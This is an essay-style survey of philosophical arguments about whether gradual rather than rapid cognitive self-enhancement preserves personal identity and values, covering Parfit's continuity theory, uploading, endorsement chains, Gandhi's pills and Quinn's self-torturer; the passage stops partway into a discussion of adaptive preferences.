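# Gradual versus rapid self-enhancement as a safeguard for identity and meaning

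## What does it mean to enhance oneself gradually, and who proposes it?

Self-enhancement means using technology to raise one's own mental capacities, whether in a living brain or in a copy of that brain run as software. Philosophers who write about it are mostly interested in gains large enough to put a person as far above today's humans as humans are above apes. Gradualism is the view that anyone who wants such a gain should reach it through many small steps rather than one or a few jumps.

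A person could go to sleep tonight and wake up with a mind far outside the human range. Given a long enough life, she could instead reach the same capacities over four hundred years, in steps so small that her friends never notice a difference from one week to the next. Since the end point is the same, any difference between rapid and gradual enhancement must lie in how she gets there.

The main worry about the overnight route is that the woman who wakes may share so little with the woman who went to sleep that it would be more accurate to say one had replaced the other. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, traces this thought to Aristotle, who held that wishing for your friend to become a god means wishing your friend out of existence. Even if she does survive, she may wake up indifferent to her husband and her work, bored by every book she loved, and with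 a new flaw in her judgement that prevents her from noticing it.

Enhancing oneself gradually also has dangers. Someone who does so might die before she finishes, or find that less patient people have overtaken her. She spends centuries understanding less than she could have. And if each week's change is too small to notice, she won't know to object to it.

### The proposals

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) presents gradual enhancement through fiction. Its narrator is a posthuman, a being with capacities far beyond any present human's, who writes to the reader as one of the reader's possible future selves. The narrator urges three transformations: securing life against ageing and disease, expanding cognition, and raising well-being. Expecting the reader to find the distance frightening, the narrator explains that the reader doesn't have to understand posthuman thoughts to set out, only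 to start in the right direction and go one step at a time. The change is profound, but it need not be more sudden than a baby's growth into an adult. The same comparison appears in the earlier version (Bostrom, 2005) and the 2020 revision.

The letter claims only that the change can be gradual, not that it must be, and its writer declines to give a timetable. Its clearest call for delay is the advice to go easy on enhancing happiness until people have the wisdom to do it right, which concerns the order of changes as much as their speed. The comparison with growing up also describes a more drastic change than it sounds, since a baby becomes an adult in about twenty years, remembers almost nothing of where it began, and never agreed to any of it.

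Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, makes a more conventional philosophical case by following one imagined life through the change. At first "you" concentrate better, notice connections you used to miss, and get more out of Proust, but you still enjoy gossip magazines. These changes all fall within the natural human range. By your 170th birthday, you are inventing new art forms and discussing thoughts no unenhanced human could have, in a language that has developed from English over the past century.

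Could that still be you? Bostrom thinks the case for saying so is strongest under seven conditions:

- the process adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it runs gradually over an extended period;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
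- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the whole change fits the story she tells about her life.

Gradualness is one of Bostrom's seven conditions, and several of the others, such as keeping one's memories, could hold or fail at any speed. Bostrom also allows that a transformation could fail to meet some of these conditions without raising any fundamental objection.

In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) gives a reason for going slowly other than staying alive. He points out that people may not know which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up until they know the options better, and suggests that careful, incremental exploration may be the only way to find out.

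The name "gradualism" comes from Walker, who uses it more narrowly, for the view that a person's identity might survive radical change if the change happens gradually. On that view, the right to enhance oneself would not entitle anyone to an overnight upgrade, but it would entitle them to a series of small interventions with the same end result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, says in *31 Laws of Fun* that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot integrate their new intelligence. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching radical enhancement by repeating moderate enhancements over generations, so that the population changes radically but no single person does.

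The main critic is the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who drew the distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels within or just beyond what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement takes them far beyond. Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement because, as he puts it in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to us depend on human-level capacities. The letter quotes a question from the philosopher John Danaher that any gradualist would want to press: why could a person not move to a posthuman state in stages, each keeping a strong link to the one before?

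### Four things that "gradual" can mean

All these writers recommend going gradually, but they do not all have the same quantity in mind. There are at least four candidates.

Step size is how much one enhancement changes a mind from how it was just before. The number of stages is how many distinct versions of the person exist between steps. Elapsed time is calendar time. The last candidate is how much life she lives between steps, meaning how much she does, feels and thinks over with her new mind before it changes again.

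For a fixed total gain, the size of each step determines the number of steps. As an illustration, if mental capacity could be measured as a single number (no such scale exists) and each step multiplied it by 1 + *s*, then *n* steps would multiply it by (1 + *s*)ⁿ. A thousandfold gain would take 10 doublings, 73 steps of 10 per cent, or 695 steps of 1 per cent. The number of steps doesn't determine how long the process takes. The 73 steps could all happen in an afternoon, or they could happen once every four years and take nearly three centuries.

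Calendar time can also differ from experienced time. The clearest case is an upload, a mind run as software copied from a brain. Bostrom describes uploading as replicating in a computer the detailed processes that would normally take place in one particular brain. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience about eighty years in a calendar month. Conversely, a patient who lay unconscious between operations could pass a century without experiencing any of it.

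| Route | Size of each step | Number of steps | Elapsed time | Life lived between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred tiny steps in one afternoon | Tiny | 100 | A few hours | Minutes |
| One large step after fifty years of preparation | Large | 1 | Fifty years | None: all fifty years come before the step |
| A hundred tiny steps, one a year, unconscious in between | Tiny | 100 | A century | None |
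| A hundred tiny steps in an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain | Tiny | 100 | One month | About ten months each time |

People could reasonably disagree about whether each of these routes is gradual. The word "pace" is also ambiguous, since it means enhancement per unit of time, which may be calendar time or the person's subjective time.

### Staying the same person

The interval between enhancements might matter because people need time to integrate each change, fitting new abilities and experiences into the memories, skills and aims they already have. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), the philosopher Max More imagines someone who loses 40 per cent of their characteristics every day and gets new ones in their place. After four days, about 13 per cent of the original characteristics are left. More doubts that anyone could come through this intact, unless the changes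 mostly spared their core values, because each round of changes would arrive before they had assimilated the last.

The same case shows the difference between two terms that the philosopher Derek Parfit made standard. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or trait. It comes in degrees and usually weakens as the two times get further apart. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On Parfit's test, as More reports it, connectedness is strong if at least half of the usual links persist over a day. The person in the example keeps 60 per cent from each day to the next, so continuity is never broken, even though almost no direct links remain between the first stage and the last.

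"Identity" is ambiguous too. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) distinguishes numerical identity, the continued existence of the same being, from narrative identity, a person's own conception of who she is: her central values, the people and roles she identifies with, and the story she would tell about her life. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" is usually asking about narrative identity. DeGrazia thinks much of the alarm about enhancement comes from confusing the two. An enhancement could plausibly change someone's self-conception, and ceasing to exist would plausibly be terrible, but a person whose self-conception changes has not thereby ceased to exist.

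Becoming posthuman can also break a person's commitments, even when his survival is not in doubt. Bostrom gives the example of Mr Bloggs, who is deeply committed to his wife, though she very much wants him not to become posthuman. Mr Bloggs might remain the same person and become healthier and cleverer, but still be worse off because he broke the commitment that mattered most to him.

### Keeping one's values, and having a life that means something

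If a person is to keep what she cares about through many stages of enhancement, someone has to check each proposed change, and the obvious candidate is the person herself. Endorsement is her informed approval of a proposed next stage, based on the values she holds at the time. An endorsement chain is a series of stages in which the person at each stage endorses the next. It is meant to guard against value drift, a change in what she cares about that she did not choose or would earlier have rejected.

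A person's desires can change without her values drifting. Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is one of a person's values exactly when she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. An enhanced person who comes to love an art form that no human could follow may therefore only have discovered a value she already had. Much of the difficulty lies in telling such a discovery from a corruption of her values, because both will feel like improvement to her.

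It also matters what sort of good she hopes to keep. A step might put her in a better mood than ever but make her friendships, her chess and her half-finished novel trivially easy or irrelevant, so that her life would arguably mean less to her. Yudkowsky makes the related point that playing one great video game after another does not add up to a life story. The blog post *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* rejects this contrast between pleasure and meaning, holding that value lies in how an experience feels and not in what it is about. Anyone who agrees has less to fear from a sudden jump, provided it is safe and feels good.

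### Four protections claimed for slowness

Gradualists tend to group together four benefits of going slowly, but any one of them could fail while the others held.

- Slowness is said to keep the person alive, in the sense that the being at the end is still her. This is the protection that Walker has in mind, and the one that the comparison with a growing baby supports most directly.
- It is said to preserve what she cares about. If she understands each step and is free to refuse it, then her values and attachments should either carry over or change only with her consent.
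- It is said to keep her experiences worth having. With enough life between steps she can use what each level of ability offers, and take it with her, before it becomes too easy to be interesting.
- It is said to let her catch mistakes. A small step should do limited damage, and a pause gives the damage time to show. Brennan wants long intervals between enhancements and a standing option to withdraw, and Yudkowsky advises preferring small cognitive changes to big ones because people who tamper with minds are outrunning their own imagination.

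## Do small steps keep you the same person?

Whether gradual enhancement preserves a person's identity depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Writers on enhancement most often start from Parfit's account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including those who reject it.

Like DeGrazia, Parfit distinguishes changing from ceasing to exist. A man who says he will be a different person after he marries doesn't mean that he will cease to exist. But Parfit adds that, on one view, some psychological changes are so great that the person does cease to exist and someone else takes his place. The overnight upgrade is an obvious candidate for such a change.

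### Links and chains

Parfit's account builds on John Locke's suggestion that memory makes someone the same person over time. Locke's version can't be right, because people forget things they did. Parfit therefore counts other psychological links, such as intentions and beliefs, as well as memories. He also lets the links form overlapping chains, so a woman who remembers nothing of a day twenty years ago is still connected to it if, on each day since, she remembered something of the day before.

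Parfit says that half the usual number of links over a day is enough for strong connectedness, but he thinks nobody could plausibly define the exact minimum. Identity cannot simply consist in strong connectedness. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C, but strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way. A man may be strongly connected to his self of yesterday, who was strongly connected to his self of the day before, and so on back, yet share few links with the man he was twenty years ago.

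Parfit's Psychological Criterion therefore bases identity on the chain. Someone today is the same person as someone in the past if psychological continuity joins them, has the right kind of cause, and has not branched to produce two successors. An earlier essay, Parfit (1973), compares continuity and connectedness to kinship. Continuity is like being related to someone, which has no degrees, since a fourth cousin is as truly a relative as a sister. Connectedness is like being closely related, which has degrees.

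The condition about causes could matter to anyone planning an operation. The narrowest version of the criterion allows only the normal causes of memory and character, and Parfit says that radical, unwanted changes produced by direct tampering with the brain would break continuity of character. He counts some deliberate changes as normal, but he doesn't say whether a chosen implant would qualify. The wider versions allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thinks we needn't choose between these versions. If an artificial eye gave a blind man the same visual experiences through an abnormal cause, this would be as good as seeing, even if someone refused to call it seeing.

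### Ninety-nine per cent at a time

Suppose each enhancement leaves 99 per cent of a person's direct links in place, and the losses are independent, with every surviving link at equal risk at each step. After *n* steps, the share of her original links remaining is 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps taken | Links kept from the stage just before | Links kept from the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
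| 69 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 458 | 99% | 1% |
| A single jump | 1% | 1% |

The slow route gives her an unbroken chain, in which she always has almost everything in common with the person she was one step earlier. But after 458 steps she is no more like the person she was at the start than if she had made the change in one jump, because either way she keeps 1 per cent of what she had.

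Holmen (2022), in *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, makes the same point by imagining a state that wants to alter criminals' memories, desires and beliefs so thoroughly that they will not offend again. Suppose four groups of features each make up a quarter of an offender's psychological connections. If doctors replace all four at once, then on Parfit's account they have killed the offender and created someone else. If they replace one group at a time, the offender survives and ends up with the same new character. Holmen doesn't conclude that this makes the gradual scheme acceptable. He thinks the moral question becomes whether the state may change a person that much, rather than whether it is killing someone, and he asks whether offenders could fit such changes into their own life stories.

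Parfit's threshold also demands much less patience than gradualists do. It applies to days, not to steps. A hundred 1 per cent changes in one afternoon would leave 37 per cent of the links, which is too few, so tiny steps are no protection if they come quickly enough. But the person in More's example, who loses 40 per cent of their characteristics every day, passes the test each time. If continuity is all that survival requires, nobody needs four hundred years to become posthuman. (For an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, a calendar day holds nearly three years of experience, so the test presumably has to use days as lived.)

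The assumption of independent losses matters too, because how much of her is preserved depends on where the changes fall as well as on their size. If every step removed a different 1 per cent of the original links, none would be left after a hundred steps. If each step adjusted the same small part of her mind, say the speed of her mental arithmetic, she could take thousands of steps and keep nearly everything else.

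### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

Parfit holds that connectedness is more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice. He also holds that neither relation gets its importance from making someone the same person. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, restates one of Parfit's arguments for the second claim using uploads. Suppose a technician copies your mind onto a computer, destroying the original, and the result is you. Now suppose the technician instead copies it onto two computers. The two uploads cannot both be you, since they are not the same person as each other, and neither has the better claim. So, on Parfit's account, neither is you. But if one copy was as good as ordinary survival, it would be absurd to regard making two as death. You had reason to want a certain relation to a future mind, rather than identity itself, and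 a second upload does not weaken that relation.

If Parfit is right, the slow route lets the person at the end count as the same person and keeps continuity, but these matter less than connectedness, which is 1 per cent between the first stage and the last on either route. In *On "The importance of self-identity"*, Parfit (1971) suggests that indifference to a distant self may be defensible if one's links to that self are weak, and that we might describe such a life as a series of successive selves. A woman at the start of her four centuries could therefore accept that the posthuman at the end will be her, and still care no more about that posthuman than about a stranger.

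In the Combined Spectrum, another thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a row of possible operations. In the first, surgeons replace a few of his cells. In each operation further along they replace more, always with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. At the far end nothing of Parfit remains, and the person who wakes up is exactly like Garbo. It is hard to believe that this person would be Parfit, but it is also hard to believe that somewhere along the row a few cells make the difference between his living and dying. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the row the question "Would that be me?" has no answer, although we know all the facts.

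He calls such questions empty, and gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded a new one? If no rule settles the matter, someone who knows what all the members did knows everything there is to know about it.

In each case in the spectrum, Parfit has a single operation. A gradualist would instead make the changes in sequence, replacing a few cells this month and a few more the next. If the wider versions of the Psychological Criterion are correct, Parfit would survive this whole process and end up with Garbo's memories and desires and none of his own, whereas the single operation at the far end would have killed him. Gradualists want this result, but it is awkward because it shows either that an unbroken chain is not enough for survival or that survival in this sense is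 worth less than people suppose.

### Is a sudden improvement closer to death?

A gradualist could reply that a chain with many links is better than one with few, even if both end in the same place. João Fabiano argues this in *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog. He starts from the common feeling that taking a pill is somehow worse than working to improve oneself. He rejects the idea that hardship itself adds value, because people could then make any achievement more valuable by making it needlessly harder.

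Fabiano's own explanation is that the value of a moment can depend on what came before it. If an alien of equal moral worth replaced you tomorrow, the day might contain just as much value taken alone, but something would have been lost. Similarly, 365 people who live for one day each don't seem to amount to one person who lives for a year. A racist who comes to care equally about everyone through years of reflection and experience passes through many closely linked stages, while one who gets the same result from a drug passes through only a handful. Fabiano infers that nearly instant enhancement is closer to death and gradual self-improvement closer to a long life, so instant enhancement is worse in itself even if it produces the same person. He extends the worry to any technology that brings improvements abruptly, including superintelligent machines with good goals.

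Effort matters to Fabiano because it brings intentions, deliberations and desires that connect the earlier person to the later one, though he says he isn't arguing for effort as such. He also complains that rapid improvement means fewer "person-stages per improvement", but the number of stages alone can't be what he needs. Surgeons could put a sleeping patient through a hundred stages in an hour, and anyone can find more stages in a life by dividing it more finely. More time alone wouldn't help either, since a patient who lies unconscious for a year between operations forms no intentions.

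Fabiano's reasons support having more thoughts, plans and desires that continue from one stage to the next. That takes some time, but the improvement itself doesn't have to be gradual. A man might be ashamed of his racism for twenty years, argue about it with his friends, try and fail to change, and finally decide to take the drug. Many intentions would connect him to the man who wakes up the next morning. Fabiano's contrast is strongest when someone takes the drug on a whim.

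The comparison with death and longevity also introduces a second difference, in how long each person may live. His example of an abrupt loss is a severe stroke, and his example of a gradual one is a long and eventful life. The long life includes decades that the stroke victim may not get, and anyone would prefer to have them, whatever happened to the links.

Suppose a woman values each future year in proportion to how many of her present links it will contain, ignoring ordinary forgetting. If she takes one 1 per cent step a year for 458 years, those years are worth about 98 full years to her. If she makes the whole change at once and then lives for 458 years, they are worth fewer than 5. If she stays as she is for 458 years and then makes the change, they are worth the full 458. Someone who values connectedness in this way therefore has a reason to delay enhancement, and the slow route appeals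 to her only because it delays most of the change.

### Additions, losses and improvements

The figures so far are based on the assumption that enhancement destroys links, but Max More, in *The Diachronic Self*, chapter 4, thinks that it often need not. He distinguishes augmentative changes, which add to or alter a characteristic while keeping at least part of it, from deteriorative ones, which weaken or remove something without adding anything to compensate. A synthetic visual system that did everything your eyes do and also let you see infrared would be purely augmentative. If it also worsened your night vision, the change would be a mixture of the two.

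In More's account, connectedness is the share of the earlier stage's characteristics that the later stage keeps, not the share of the later stage's characteristics that came from the earlier one. If someone became posthuman by expanding their mind a thousandfold and kept everything they started with, the original would be a tiny part of the result, but connectedness would still be 100 per cent, so there would be no need to spread the change over centuries.

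He uses the point against the philosopher Raymond Martin, who imagines a quick, painless operation that would make you the person you most want to be but erase many of your memories. Martin expects most people to accept, and infers that they care more about becoming their ideal selves than about continuing to exist. In reply, More argues that most of them would continue to exist. He thinks memories of past experiences make up only a small part of a person's identity, and values make up much more. Someone who values honesty would not have a liar as their ideal self, so the ideal self will keep the person's values, which matter most to their identity.

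A very large gain in intelligence would probably take some things away from a mind as well as add to it. More concedes that some new traits push out old ones. Someone who gains serenity, for example, has to give up anger. A mind that understood far more would presumably also drop many of its old beliefs, and might lose its taste for whatever it found too simple. More also insists that the number of links that survive depends on how much changes, not on whether the change is for the better, so a drastic, sudden improvement can replace a person just as a massive stroke can.

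Ordinary judgements do not match More's view. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* discusses experiments based on the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron spike through the head and who, in the popular version, turned from kind to cruel. Tobia gave people that version and a reversed one, in which a cruel man became kind. The change was the same size in both, but more people judged that the man after the accident was a different person when he had become cruel.

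In a further experiment, about 120 participants considered the case of John, who has a car accident and then brain surgery in which doctors transplant part of another brain. He wakes up either cruel where he had been kind, or kind where he had been cruel, and asks a laboratory to destroy data that only John has the right to destroy. Participants rated whether the man was still John, and so could have the data destroyed, on a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 7. The average was 2.77 when John had improved and 3.80 when he had got worse, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Both averages fall on the "same person" side of the midpoint. Tobia adds that Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels found that whether a change was for better or worse also affected people's judgements about themselves, and that other researchers found such an effect in judgements about countries and bands.

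All of Tobia's stories involve a sudden accident followed by surgery, so they cannot show whether people would more readily see someone as the same person if the change were slow. But participants' answers do count against one of the gradualist's assumptions, that any sudden and drastic change strikes people as a replacement. Many participants thought a man was still the same person after an abrupt reversal of character, especially if they liked the result. However, the improvement in these stories is moral. Most people would want a cruel friend to become kind, but becoming incomprehensibly clever may not seem so plainly good. Approval of the change may also have affected the answers more than any view about identity did, which would make them weak evidence about whether the original person survives.

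### Cocoons and silicon neurons

Walker offers gradualism as one answer to Aristotle's objection, but he isn't sure it is needed. He suspects that we trust slow change because it is nearly the only kind we have seen in people. To question this trust, he invents *Homo lamarkian*, a species whose babies look just like human babies until they are two days old, then turn overnight into adults with full command of their language and culture. Would it be wrong to say that the baby and the adult are the same individual? Caterpillars already do something similar, and Walker suggests that we can picture the brain surgery taking place in a large cocoon if that helps.

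The example shows that an individual can survive a huge and sudden gain. It is less helpful for thinking about loss, because a two-day-old baby has hardly any memories, plans or convictions to lose, while the woman who goes to sleep before her upgrade has a lifetime of them.

How much change a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is. Parfit illustrates this with two examples. A Camberwell Beauty remains one organism as it changes from an egg to a caterpillar, a chrysalis and then a butterfly. But an artist who repaints a self-portrait until it becomes a portrait of his father destroys the first painting, even if he takes ten years and even though the two pictures are more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly. People therefore have to decide whether minds are more like insects or portraits before they can say whether changing slowly helps preserve a mind.

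Some philosophers think a person is a living organism. Holmen notes that on such views, someone stops existing when the organism dies. It follows that a person would survive an overnight upgrade to her living brain even if it changed her drastically, but an upload would not be her no matter how gradual the transfer was.

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, raises the problem for patternism, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for the view that a person is a pattern of information. She starts with a case from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, in which a young officer remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he remembers being an officer but has forgotten the flogging. If shared memory makes people the same, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is impossible. Schneider suggests that patternists might avoid this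 contradiction by allowing gradual changes of pattern, perhaps only those that mimic the way a brain naturally changes.

Parfit's overlapping chains of psychological connections already resolve Reid's example of the general. Schneider's next challenge is harder for gradualists, because becoming posthuman takes more than natural-looking change. She asks whether adding a memory chip for law school, or a new sense such as echolocation, would be too sharp a break. Surgeons could perhaps introduce echolocation very slowly, but human brains don't normally develop it at any speed. A rule that permits only changes resembling normal development might therefore rule out becoming posthuman even gradually.

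She then attacks slow replacement directly. Imagine that a machine scans you, destroys your brain, and builds an exact duplicate on another planet. Schneider argues that the duplicate is not you. If the machine had left you alive, the duplicate would plainly have been someone else, and whether you live or die can't determine who the duplicate is. Now suppose that at each visit to a clinic your doctor replaces 1 per cent of your neurons with silicon ones that do the same job. You are clearly still you after the first visit, but by the last you are made entirely of new material, as the duplicate was. No visit in between could plausibly be the one that ended you, and Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

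Parfit would object on two points. Under his rule against branching, it matters whether the original is still alive. He also agrees that there is no critical percentage, but concludes that the question is empty in the middle cases. If Schneider is right about the duplicate, however, spreading the procedure over more visits cannot save the patient. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI*, apply similar reasoning to an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If you are essentially your brain, they say, Merge is unsafe even at that pace, because it replaces parts of the brain. They recommend humility about what persons are, and for now prefer biological enhancements to ones that replace the brain's material.

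### If identity is all or nothing

Many people will feel that percentages are irrelevant here, because tomorrow morning either she will wake up or she won't. Weir calls this the intuitive view. On this view, a person's identity is a further fact beyond her psychology and her body, and it probably requires something like an indivisible soul. On the opposing view, which Weir calls revisionary and which Parfit held, identity consists only in physical or psychological continuities.

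Weir argues that people who want to become posthuman need both the intuitive view and the revisionary view at once. They say we should want to become posthuman because we will escape death and enjoy a far better life. This assumes that our own future existence matters a great deal, and if Parfit is right, it matters that much only on the intuitive view. They also say becoming posthuman is possible because a person is a pattern that technology can preserve, which is true only on the revisionary view.

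The philosopher Ernest Sosa responds to the dilemma by arguing that people who learn that identity is only unbranched continuity should start valuing such continuity. Similarly, someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start loving such solids, not stop loving cubes. Weir replies that a man who prized amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness could reasonably lose interest after learning that it was ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether people's concern for their own futures ever rested on a belief in something like a soul. If it did not, they have no reason to give up that concern, and the dilemma is much weaker for them.

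Gradual change isn't necessary for survival according to an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, which Weir considers, though the argument's first steps might seem to help someone who keeps the intuitive view. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of your brain with a silicon circuit that performs the same function. Chalmers thinks you would survive, because otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing us without our noticing. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement until the whole brain is silicon. Having used the gradual case to make survival plausible, Chalmers argues that if you survive when this takes years, you should also survive when it takes minutes, or no time at all.

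Weir doesn't accept that a person survives even gradual uploading. He thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would keep doing the neurons' work, but Chalmers can't assume that this preserves the person, because that is what he set out to prove. Chalmers also says that families would come to regard gradual uploading as survival. Weir cites Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's objection that families would react the same way to a replica they couldn't tell from the original. The objection applies equally to the gradualist's appeal to friends who notice no difference from one week to the next.

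Suppose there is a soul, or some other further fact, and that enhancement might separate it from the mind that carries on. If the danger depends only on the total amount of change, 458 small steps are as risky as one jump. If large shocks cause the separation, small steps are safer. If every operation carries some danger of its own, however little it changes, small steps are worse. At one chance in a thousand per operation, a woman who had 458 of them would run about a 37 per cent risk of not being there at the end. Gradualists need the second possibility to be true, and on the intuitive view nobody knows how to find out whether it is. Weir doubts that even a superintelligent machine could, because facts about brains and minds do not settle facts about souls, and more computation would not change that.

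Pausing between steps wouldn't help her find out either, because whoever woke up after a fatal step would remember the previous evening, feel sure that she had survived, and sincerely recommend taking the next step.

Weir advises keeping enhancements modest. Those who believe in a further fact about identity should avoid accidentally replacing themselves, and those who value only the continuities should want them to stay as strong as possible. This advice limits how much a person should change in total, so a gradualist who plans to enhance radically, however slowly, would still be ignoring it.

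## If every stage approves the next, would the first approve the last?

A woman might survive four centuries of enhancement and still end up with values that would have horrified her at the start. Gradualists hope to prevent this with an endorsement chain, in which she takes each step only if she approves of it. She may therefore approve of the final result when she reaches it, but it doesn't follow that she would have approved of it at the start.

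### Why the approvals don't add up

Number her stages from 0, the woman before any enhancement, to *n*, the posthuman at the end. One stage approves another if, knowing the relevant facts, she would rather become that other stage than stay as she is. An endorsement chain then requires that:

stage *i* approves stage *i* + 1, for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The gradualist's conclusion that stage 0 approves stage *n* doesn't follow from each stage approving the next. Similarly, Ann may trust Ben, and Ben may trust Carl, without Ann trusting Carl. Each of the *n* approvals comes from a different stage, and stage 0 gives only the first.

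If every stage approves the next, the first would also approve the last under two conditions. All the stages would have to rank the possibilities in the same order, and that ranking would have to be transitive, meaning that anyone who puts B above A and C above B also puts C above A. Stage 0 would then agree with every later verdict and so rank the last stage above itself. If the first stage still rejects the last, either the ranking changed along the way or it was never transitive. There is a well-known thought experiment for each case.

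### Gandhi's pills

In Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. He is then offered $1 million to take a different pill, which reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. Gandhi takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

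The original Gandhi might calmly decide to take five pills and stop, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, and he minds murder slightly less. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but falling to 90 per cent doesn't seem disastrous to him.

Suppose Gandhi's reluctance starts at 100, each pill lowers it by one point, and at every level he will accept a drop of up to five points from where he is, but no more. The Gandhi at 100 accepts 95, the Gandhi at 95 accepts 90, and so on. After twenty such moves his reluctance is 0, and he has taken a hundred pills and collected $100 million. He approved of each move when he made it, but the original Gandhi would have accepted only the first, since he rejects anything below 95.

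The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Each Gandhi cares less about the subject than his predecessor did, so his tolerance could plausibly be one point wider. In that case, the sequence would reach the bottom in eleven moves.

Making the moves smaller would not help either. If no Gandhi would accept a drop of more than one point, the slide would take a hundred moves and end in the same place. A single jump from 100 to 0 would have been safer, because the original Gandhi would have judged the whole change himself and refused. This is awkward for gradualists, because if the only safeguard is the approval of whoever is about to change, small steps can lead to a change that the original person would have rejected as a whole.

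An enhancement could have the same structure as Gandhi's pills. Suppose that each upgrade makes a woman noticeably better at mathematics and slightly less interested in her husband's conversation. Each time, she thinks the gain is worth the loss, but she also has a little less reason than before to see it as a loss.

All these Gandhis look only one move ahead. Suppose instead that each could predict exactly what his successors would do, and took a one-point pill only if the slide would end within five points of where he stood. A Gandhi at 5 would take the pill, since he can fall no further than 0. A Gandhi at 6 would refuse, because his successors would keep taking pills until they reached 0, six points below him. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi at any multiple of six up to 96 would refuse. The original Gandhi would therefore take four pills and stop at 96 without outside restraint. If the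 Gandhi at 96 wrongly believed that he could stop at 95, his successors would continue to 90 before stopping.

Foresight of this kind would protect a person without requiring her values to stay fixed. But each stage has to predict the choices of all the stages after it. This is hard for a person who becomes more intelligent with every step, because her later selves would understand things she can't.

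### A man who never changes his mind

The second thought experiment comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account (*Dynamic Choice*, 2007), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may try all of them, but he must then go back to his current setting and decide whether to move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

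Each week it seems sensible to move up, because he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. If he moves up every week, he reaches the top after just over nineteen years, with $10 million and in terrible pain. White (2017) notes that by then he would give back all the money to have the device turned off.

Both men make a series of choices that look reasonable and end badly, but the self-torturer's values never change. On the first day he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000, and nineteen years later he still would. His choices end badly because his preferences form a loop. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Gandhi's case doesn't require a loop, because each Gandhi could have consistent preferences that differ slightly from those of the one before.

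Asking the person at the latest stage whether they are happy with the result could catch the self-torturer's mistake, but it would miss Gandhi's. The self-torturer regrets where he ended up and would gladly go back if he could. The Gandhi at 0 has $100 million, no objection to murder and no regrets. If someone offered him his old pacifism back for free, he might see no reason to take it.

It's less clear what the self-torturer ought to do. As Tenenbaum and Raffman note in *Vague Projects*, he seems irrational whichever way he chooses. If he keeps going, he ends up in agony, and if he stops at any particular setting, he turns down $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel. Quinn's answer is that he should make a reasonable plan at the start and stick to it, even though he will want to go one setting further when he reaches the planned stopping point. His values are the same at the start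 and the end, so the plan doesn't commit him to anything he would later reject. This advice is harder to give to Gandhi, because later Gandhis will disagree with the values of the man who made the plan.

### Improvements that never lead back

Economists have a version of this problem. They usually judge a change by whether people prefer the result, but what people have affects what they prefer. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he looks for conditions under which it still makes sense to call a change an improvement.

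He defines an improving sequence as a series of situations (baskets of goods, in his model) in which a person used to one situation prefers the next. This is an endorsement chain for consumers. He calls preferences adaptive if getting used to a change never makes a person regret it. Suppose you live in Berlin and would prefer to live in Paris. If your preferences are adaptive, you will still prefer Paris after you have settled there.

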